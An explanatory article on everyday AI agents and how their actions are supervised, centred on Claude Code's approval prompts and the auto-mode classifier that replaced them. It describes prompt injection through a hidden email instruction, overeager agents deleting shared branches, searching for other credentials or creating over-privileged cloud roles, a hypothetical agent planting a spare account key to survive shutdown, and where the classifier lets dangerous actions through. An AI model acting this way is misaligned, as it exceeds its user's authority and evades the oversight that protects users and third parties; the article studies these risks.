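# AI agents in everyday use: coding agents, browser agents and personal agents acting for people

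## What it means for a language model to act for someone

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions as well as write text. If someone wants to return a kettle, a language model without tools can only explain how, while an agent can find the receipt in their email, open the shop's website, fill in the form and write to customer service. Agents reached ordinary users during 2025 and 2026 as programming tools, web browsers and general helpers for errands and correspondence.

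Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) for a model that works out for itself how to get what the user wants, rather than following a fixed script as a simpler program would. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, adds in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that an agent uses the information it finds in a cycle of planning and acting that carries a task through several steps. In its view, looking things up is not enough, since many chatbots can already search the web. The person an agent acts for is its user. Anyone else who is affected by the work but did not ask for it is a third party.

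### The loop

A language model acts by writing text. Some of that text is a tool call, a request for one action, such as running a command, fetching a web page or sending a message. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as text.

Anthropic's developer documentation describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The harness runs the calls and adds their results to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and replies again. When a reply contains no tool call, the cycle stops and that reply goes to the user.

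In a small example from Anthropic, a user asks a model to fix the failing tests in a program (tests are short pieces of code that check whether other code works). The model first asks to run the tests, and three fail. It then asks to read two files, the code and its tests. Next it edits the code and runs the tests again, and they all pass. In its fourth reply, it reports the fix in a sentence. The model requested five actions in response to one line from the user, and a bigger job can take dozens.

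Each step an agent takes depends on the result of the one before, so neither the user nor the company that made the agent can know in advance exactly what it will do. Most supervision of agents happens after the model requests a call and before the harness runs it. The harness can run the call, refuse it, or show the user a permission prompt, which asks for approval of that one action. If the call is refused, the model receives the refusal as another result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not go on.

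The conversation also mixes text that a person would keep apart: the user's instructions, web pages and emails from strangers. The model has to work out which of these to obey. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. A user who says "don't delete anything" at the start cannot be sure that the model will still have that instruction some hours later.

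### Where an agent gets its access

Computers and websites identify people by credentials such as a password, a key, or a token that a program presents in place of a password. A system that receives a valid credential generally cannot distinguish between a person and a program presenting it, so an agent can act almost anywhere its user can. The three common kinds of agent differ mainly in how they get that access.

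A coding agent does software work by reading and changing files and running commands. Claude Code, the best-documented example, came out on 24 February 2025 and became generally available on 22 May, according to the AI Agent Index's entry *Claude Code*. It runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, with the programmer's own permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A programmer's machine often holds keys to an employer's databases and servers, and commands written by a model can use those keys just as the programmer's own commands can.

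A browser agent reads, clicks and types on websites, often while logged in as its user. OpenAI launched one in its Atlas browser on 21 October 2025. Such an agent may not need a password, because the browser already stores cookies, the small files that let a site remember that someone has logged in. Atlas users could also run the agent in a logged-out mode, in which it used none of the existing cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. OpenAI recommended that mode in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) as a way to limit the risk of the agent acting as the user. The help page *ChatGPT agent* describes another arrangement, in which the agent works in a browser on a remote computer and pauses when a site asks for a login so that the user can take over and sign in.

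A personal agent connects to a person's email, calendar, messages and payments, and it can work without being prompted each time. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, drew wide attention in early 2026, and Meta modelled its own agent, Muse, on it, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. Meta introduced Muse on 8 September 2026, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and OpenAI presented its rival, Dots, on 29 September. Both store passwords so that the software can log in with them without showing them to the model, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) and The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*.

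A model that never sees a password cannot leak it, but it can still act in the account that the password opens. A credential with a built-in limit also restricts what the model can do. When Muse shops at a business outside Stripe's own payment network, Stripe issues it a card number that works once, for the purchase the user approved. An agent that misused this card number could do far less damage than one that misused the user's ordinary card.

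The three kinds of agent are already becoming harder to tell apart. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, also works from within Claude Code. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 9 August 2026 for its Atlas browser and moved its browser agent into ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. So a product's name is a poor guide to its risks. The accounts the agent can reach and what it can do in them are a better guide.

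### One errand, step by step

Suppose a user tells a personal agent, "Please return the kettle I bought last week." The agent might take these steps.

| Step | Can the user undo it? | Does it touch a third party? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the user's email for the order number | Nothing to undo, since nothing has changed | No |
| Log in to the shop's website | Yes, by logging out | Hardly; the shop records a visit |
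| Fill in the return form | Yes, until the agent submits it | No |
| Submit the form | Only if the shop allows it | Yes; the shop expects a parcel and may start a refund |
| Send the seller a message asking for a collection | No | Yes; someone reads it and may act on it |

Until the agent presses the submit button, its work is a private draft. After that, other people are involved and the user can no longer undo it alone. Agent makers tend to place their permission prompts around this point. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, the agent waits for the user's agreement before making purchases, taking financial actions or doing anything irreversible. xAI, which makes the Grok models, advises users to set explicit limits on sending messages, publishing, buying, deleting or overwriting data, changing permissions and accepting legal terms. It also points out that an approval covers only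 the proposed action and does not reverse work already done, so saying no at step five does not undo the kettle return if the agent has already submitted it.

Reading is mostly harmless on its own, but whatever the agent reads stays in the conversation, where it can influence later steps or end up in the message to the seller.

Suppose the model picks out the wrong order number, one for a lamp. If a chatbot gives the user that number, the user may well notice the mistake before anything happens. If an agent submits the form, the shop is already processing a return for the lamp. A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent acts on its own errors immediately, which leaves a person little or no time to catch them. Speed makes this worse. The DRCF observes that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes it hard for a user to follow.

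An agent's final report, like any other answer from a language model, can be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight. The flight is booked only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

In software work, an agent's changes to the user's own files are easier to undo than its changes to anything beyond them. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so the user can restore it, but Anthropic notes that these copies cannot undo changes to remote systems such as databases or live services. The company later scored the harm of different actions while testing auto mode, a setting in which a classifier, not the user, decides whether each risky action may run. On the scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), overwriting a scratch file on one's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a database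 that a business is running on scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Scores rise with how permanent the damage is and how many people it reaches. The two often go together because it is hard to take back what other people have already received.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) sorts the reasons an agent might do something dangerous into four categories, which are useful well beyond Claude Code.

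The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and works towards it but takes a step the user never authorised. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, an agent lost access partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. Anthropic considers this behaviour hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to find and the action looks like sensible problem-solving. In the kettle errand, an overeager agent might find that the return period had expired and tell the shop that the kettle arrived broken.

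In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent has the facts wrong. It might believe that a shared resource is a test copy, or that somebody else's work is its user's. In one example from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", referring to a computation running on a shared cluster of machines. The agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to a colleague.

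In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in a page, file or message so that an agent reading it obeys the outsider instead of its user. The attack exploits the mixed record described above, in which instructions and reading matter arrive by the same route. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a user asks for draft replies to some emails, one of which contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's other mail to the attacker. OpenAI gave a similar warning when it launched Atlas, telling users in agent mode that attackers might "take actions as you on logged in sites", as quoted in Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025).

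Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own. For example, an agent logged in to return the kettle might secretly create a spare key to the account so that it could keep working after its user switched it off. In March 2026 Anthropic said that it did not see this in practice, though it tested each new model for it. In September it published a study of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It concluded that the models had pursued the assigned task recklessly but showed no sign of other goals. Anthropic was judging its own models, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had given the same interpretation of the incidents known by July.

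The September study also makes the fourfold division seem less clear. Anthropic called the recklessness a form of misalignment, a term it had reserved in March for a model with a goal of its own. A model can evidently be misaligned while doing only the job it was given, which makes it hard to say where overeagerness ends and misalignment begins.

All four causes can look identical from outside, since a deleted database is gone whichever one was responsible. Anthropic therefore responds to all of them by blocking the action. On its help page, OpenAI advises users to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything". This should help against overeager actions, because a precise request leaves less to the agent's initiative, but it protects much less against text planted by an attacker. Giving the agent access to fewer accounts limits the damage from all four causes, but also limits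 what the agent can do.

The cause matters more when someone has to answer for the damage. With prompt injection, there is an attacker to blame, if they can be found. Otherwise, the question is whether responsibility falls on the user, who gave the instruction and the access, or on the company that supplied the agent. The person who lost the data or received the message may have had no dealings with either.

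## How much people let Claude Code do alone

Once an agent has access to an account, its user still has to decide how closely to watch it. The best evidence on what users decide is about coding agents, and most of it comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and can see how customers use it. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on Claude Code sessions, each followed from the user's first request to the end of the work. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic couldn't reliably join the API calls into sessions, so it studied them one at a time. For privacy reasons, Claude did most of the reading and labelling, including estimates of how risky a call was and whether a person was involved.

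### How long it runs

The study measures the length of turns, which begin when Claude Code starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that the fall was partly due to the new users and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

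Researchers outside the company found a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish logs of their work with coding agents. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. In those sessions, the median turn took about 20 seconds, and about one turn in 1,000 took longer than 55 minutes. These programmers are early adopters working on public projects, and 16% of the sessions come from the project behind the logging tool, so they may not resemble programmers at, for example, a bank.

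Running time is only a rough guide to how much a person has handed over, since a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn. Long runs can also be mostly waiting. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude Code agents built eleven features of an iPhone app in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time. One Claude Code session managed the others: it approved each agent's plan, had two other agents review the finished code, and merged the result into the app. This is one programmer's night, but minutes per turn wouldn't measure this kind of delegation.

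### Approving less and interrupting more

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions.

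Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because users who turn off permission prompts lose the chance to refuse an action before it happens. If Claude Code is about to edit the wrong file, a user who approves each step can refuse the edit at the prompt, while a user who has turned prompts off has to notice the edit and interrupt the agent. People who turn off prompts therefore have more reason to interrupt, even if they object to the same things as before.

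Anthropic reads the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That may be right, but Anthropic also suggests that experienced users take on harder jobs that need more correcting. The reasons for interrupting seldom seem urgent. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even when users interrupt 9% of turns, about 91% run without interruption, and the figures don't show whether users were watching those turns and were satisfied or weren't watching at all.

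Some evidence suggests that people check less as they hand over more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, found that those who gave their agents more autonomy also more often approved things without close review. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, so a prompt doesn't guarantee that someone reviews the action closely. More than half of those surveyed said they would want agents' autonomy to be bounded, observable and reversible before giving them more.

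Much supervision happens before the agent starts or after it stops. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it live and reviewed the results. The SWE-chat logs fit this description. Users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code's turns but objected to the result of about 46%, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it did not work. Across all the agents in the logs, interruptions also cluster just after an agent finishes its plan. The call that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but almost 15% of the last calls before an interruption.

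Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits software, because a programmer can test code and throw it away before anyone uses it, but a review at that stage would be too late for the kettle errand.

An agent can also hand back control by asking a question. Anthropic reported that on complex tasks Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with Claude Code asking for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Part of the gap may arise because they appear to count only uses of a special question tool, which would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, so users would be unwise to rely on it to ask when it needs help.

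### What agents do in other companies' software

The API sample covers thousands of customers who built their own agents. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

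A share of 0.8% still means 8,000 irreversible actions in every million calls. Users presumably wanted most of these, such as messages sent to customers. But if one in a hundred were a mistake, every million calls would include 80 irreversible mistakes.

These percentages could be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic checked some of the labels by hand, it found that Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no person involved, but sometimes labelled a person as involved when none was. The 73% figure therefore probably overstates direct supervision. But a customer's staff may also review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic could not separate real actions from tests, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls, including attempts to steal data, were security exercises. Because the sample counts calls, an agent that edits files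 all day counts for far more than one that makes a single payment. The sample also covers only Claude, and agents built on other companies' models may behave differently.

Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It also suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

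*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) looks beyond one company's models. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gathered 177,436 tools that agents can call, all created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. Some tools only read data or help an agent analyse it, while "action" tools change something, such as by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of tool use, largely because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Software work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of their use.

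"Use" here means downloads, and Stein could find download counts for only about a fifth of the packages that contain the tools. A download does not show that an agent ever called the tool, and the download sites serve programmers, which probably inflates the share of software. The shift towards action is harder to attribute to these limits. It means that more agents have tools that can change things outside the conversation, however much freedom their users then allow them.

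### What the user needs to know

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Overeager actions, such as the attempt to delete branches on a shared server, tend to come from execution decisions. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and occasionally to more than a hundred.

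Claude also rated how well each user understood the task, from novice to expert. The rating depends more on knowledge of the subject than on programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and catching the case it gets wrong. A session counted as a "verified success" if Claude judged that the user had succeeded and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. This happened in 15% of novice sessions and 28–33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's.

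Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. People with a working knowledge of the problem seem able to direct the agent nearly as well as experts do.

Experts' prompts also led to more work, about 12 actions each compared with five for novices. This is mildly reassuring because the people who delegate most at a time tend to be those best able to notice mistakes. But the expertise ratings may be partly circular. Claude judged expertise in part by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly may have made its user look like a novice. A session also counted as successful if the user got what they wanted, even if it caused trouble for a colleague. The study left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes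 as a substantial share of activity.

### What has changed since February

Some of the February figures describe settings that Anthropic has since replaced. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. New users on those plans no longer begin by approving every action, so the rise from 20% to over 40% is a poor guide to how they will behave. Anthropic reported that by that summer, 25% of interactive sessions already started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

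A later edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, its series on how people use Claude, suggests that a product's design strongly affects how much people delegate. Claude rated its own autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. In the chat and office products, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model.

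People are also letting agents write more of their code. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" when an agent writes more than 99% of the code that the programmer saves to the project. These sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in the latest months of their data. The number of projects in the collection more than tripled between April and September, so newcomers with different habits may account for part of the rise.

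### Could the models handle more?

In February Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns had lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually making more use of abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cited an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

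The longest turn of about 45 minutes and the five-hour time horizon measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure the overhang. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon by how long a human expert needs for the task, and a model may finish the same task much faster. The five-hour figure also assumes a 50% success rate, so someone who hands over a task of that length needs a way to tell whether the agent has succeeded.

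Later estimates are higher but less certain. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve fast on work that a computer can check, but they were weaker on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

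Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. The overhang is therefore most plausible for well-specified programming with good tests, where people already delegate most, and much less plausible for open-ended work.

People shouldn't necessarily leave a model to work alone just because it can do the work. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk to people increases as they give an agent more control. They sort systems into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no influence on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses tools and, higher still, decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs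 new code beyond limits set in advance.

When an agent has more autonomy, an early error can affect more of the later steps, an attacker who hijacks the agent can do more with it, and its developers are less able to foresee what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues add that if a system is right most of the time, people are more likely to trust it when it is wrong. They accept that partial autonomy has benefits, but see no clear benefit from the highest level of autonomy that would justify the risk.

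They reached this view by reviewing research and product claims, without counting accidents. In Anthropic's API data, high risk and high autonomy seldom went together. On scales from 1 to 10, routine system monitoring scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. This doesn't refute the view, because people choose where to let an agent run freely, and it makes sense to begin where little can go wrong. The scores cannot show what would happen if agents handled medical records as freely as they monitor systems.

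The SWE-chat data offer some support for Mitchell and colleagues. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of code in vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The projects may differ in other ways, and a scanner detects only the weaknesses it has rules for. If the difference is real, though, much of the harm falls on people who later use the software, who had no say in how closely the programmer checked it.

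The disagreement over what to do about this is narrower than the phrase "deployment overhang" suggests. Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, but wants them to be able to monitor an agent and intervene. Mitchell and colleagues ask for reliable ways to override an agent and clear boundaries on what it can do. Boundaries, such as keeping the agent out of a company's live database, still apply while the user is asleep, whereas monitoring and overrides only work if someone notices the problem in time.

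## Claude Code's approval prompts and the classifier that replaced them

For its first year and a half, Claude Code relied mainly on its users to stop dangerous actions, using permission prompts that protected people only if they read them. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions in a row stop paying attention to what they are approving.

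### Why people stopped reading

Users who accept 97% of prompts may still be reviewing them carefully, if 97% of the commands are harmless. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of prompts for single actions. A plan explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a prompt often shows one line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval and concludes that single-command prompts, the most common kind, give people the least information. The 39% doesn't measure how many dangers people catch, though, because someone may reject a plan if they wanted a different feature.

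*Aegis OS* (2026), a paper that proposes another way of supervising agents, calculates that 52 recorded coding sessions would have produced 8,016 approval prompts even if the user had allowed common harmless commands in advance. That is about 154 prompts per session, or one for every three or four actions. The sessions were long, averaging 540 actions each, and a small job would need far fewer prompts.

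Many users avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. By June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code in the terminal had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were very broad. About 43% of users had rules such as one that allows any Python program. Since a Python program can do almost anything on a computer, a rule like this leaves the user little to approve.

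*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. In 31, the user had seen a prompt that showed the command but not what it would do to their files. These counts can't show whether automatic approval is more dangerous than approval prompts, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

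Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not much more careful with approval prompts. In the survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code said they often approve some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. Awareness of the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. Warning people to read more carefully is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

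Before auto mode, users who were tired of prompts had two main alternatives. They could turn prompts off or run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that limits what its commands can reach. Anthropic has reported that its sandbox cut prompts by 84%. But a sandbox needs more configuration for each new thing the agent has to do, and work that needs the internet or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

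### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced on 24 March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, sorts the actions the model requests into three groups. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once, as do actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers normally keep a project history and can review the changes later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, and changes to files elsewhere on the machine, goes to the classifier, a second model. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one allowing all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

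In Anthropic's example, an agent fixing failing tests makes five requests. The two file reads and the code edit need no check. The two test runs go to the classifier because each one runs a command.

The classifier works in two stages:

1. It gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this point and run immediately.
2. If the first answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it gives a final answer.

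At both stages the classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has requested. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning or explanations, because an agent might argue persuasively for a bad action, for instance by claiming the user had already agreed to it. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, because an attacker's text would enter through web pages and files. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks facts it could use. If an agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

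Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the results made it catch fewer overeager actions. With even the user's messages removed, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

More than twenty standing rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, turning off security logs, or changing shared systems without review. The classifier then decides whether the user authorised the particular action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't give the agent permission to change anything. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes.

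When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running in a mode with no user to ask, it stops. A separate check scans incoming text for prompt injection and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious.

In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another case, an employee asked for permission to read billing data, and Claude tried to create a role with full control of the company's cloud account. A tired person could easily approve either command because each looks like a step towards finishing the job.

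### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three collections of actions before releasing it.

| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, in 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions let through, in 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions let through, in 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

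The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying by reducing wrongful blocks from about one in every 12 harmless actions to about one in 250. But it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. Of the 52 overeager actions, three or four got through with the first stage alone, and about nine got through with both.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic said it had tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

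Fifty-two cases are too few to measure a miss rate precisely. If the classifier missed nine, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. A classifier that normally misses anywhere from one in ten to one in four dangerous actions could miss nine of 52 by chance. The 10,000 harmless actions are enough to measure the rate of wrongful blocks to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

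The interval accounts only for sampling error, and the 52 cases have other weaknesses. They come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which could make the classifier look better on them than it would on new cases.

Anthropic said auto mode was a large improvement for people who had turned approval prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The case for making it everyone's default therefore depended on how carefully most people reviewed actions.

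### People against the classifier

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave these commands to the classifier.

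The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier stopped alone, and 110 would still have got through.

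Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This supports the idea of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some testers may not have understood what the commands would do.

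The testers were paid to complete tasks in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. They had little reason to fear a deleted database and might read commands more carefully at work. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. To match the classifier, people at work would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. That seems unlikely for most users, given the survey answers about approving actions without close review.

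The classifier's 89% is easier to doubt. The planted commands were clearly dangerous and had nothing to do with the tester's task. That probably made them easier to catch for a classifier whose known weakness is misreading consent, because nothing in the user's messages would have seemed to authorise them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March figure of 0.4% suggests that the classifier didn't block everything, but it comes from different data and an earlier version.

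Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. The share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen it.

### Sessions from real use

The experiment measured whether people and the classifier stop a dangerous command. To study how often harm occurs in ordinary work, Anthropic separately examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated how severe each harmful action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

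Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a business's live database. The gap also appeared at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and ten in each group did serious harm. If the safety system flagged 160 manual sessions and 415 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

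Users also chose their own mode at the time, and some chose manual approval because the work was risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who normally uses auto mode but checks each command by hand when working on live systems. If many people do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions simply because more can go wrong in them. The comparison fits the experiment's result, but it is much weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

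### What outsiders found

Anthropic made the product, designed most of these tests and chose which results to publish. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which introduces a public test, criticises companies' tests of their own agents for covering only one agent on a closed set of cases.

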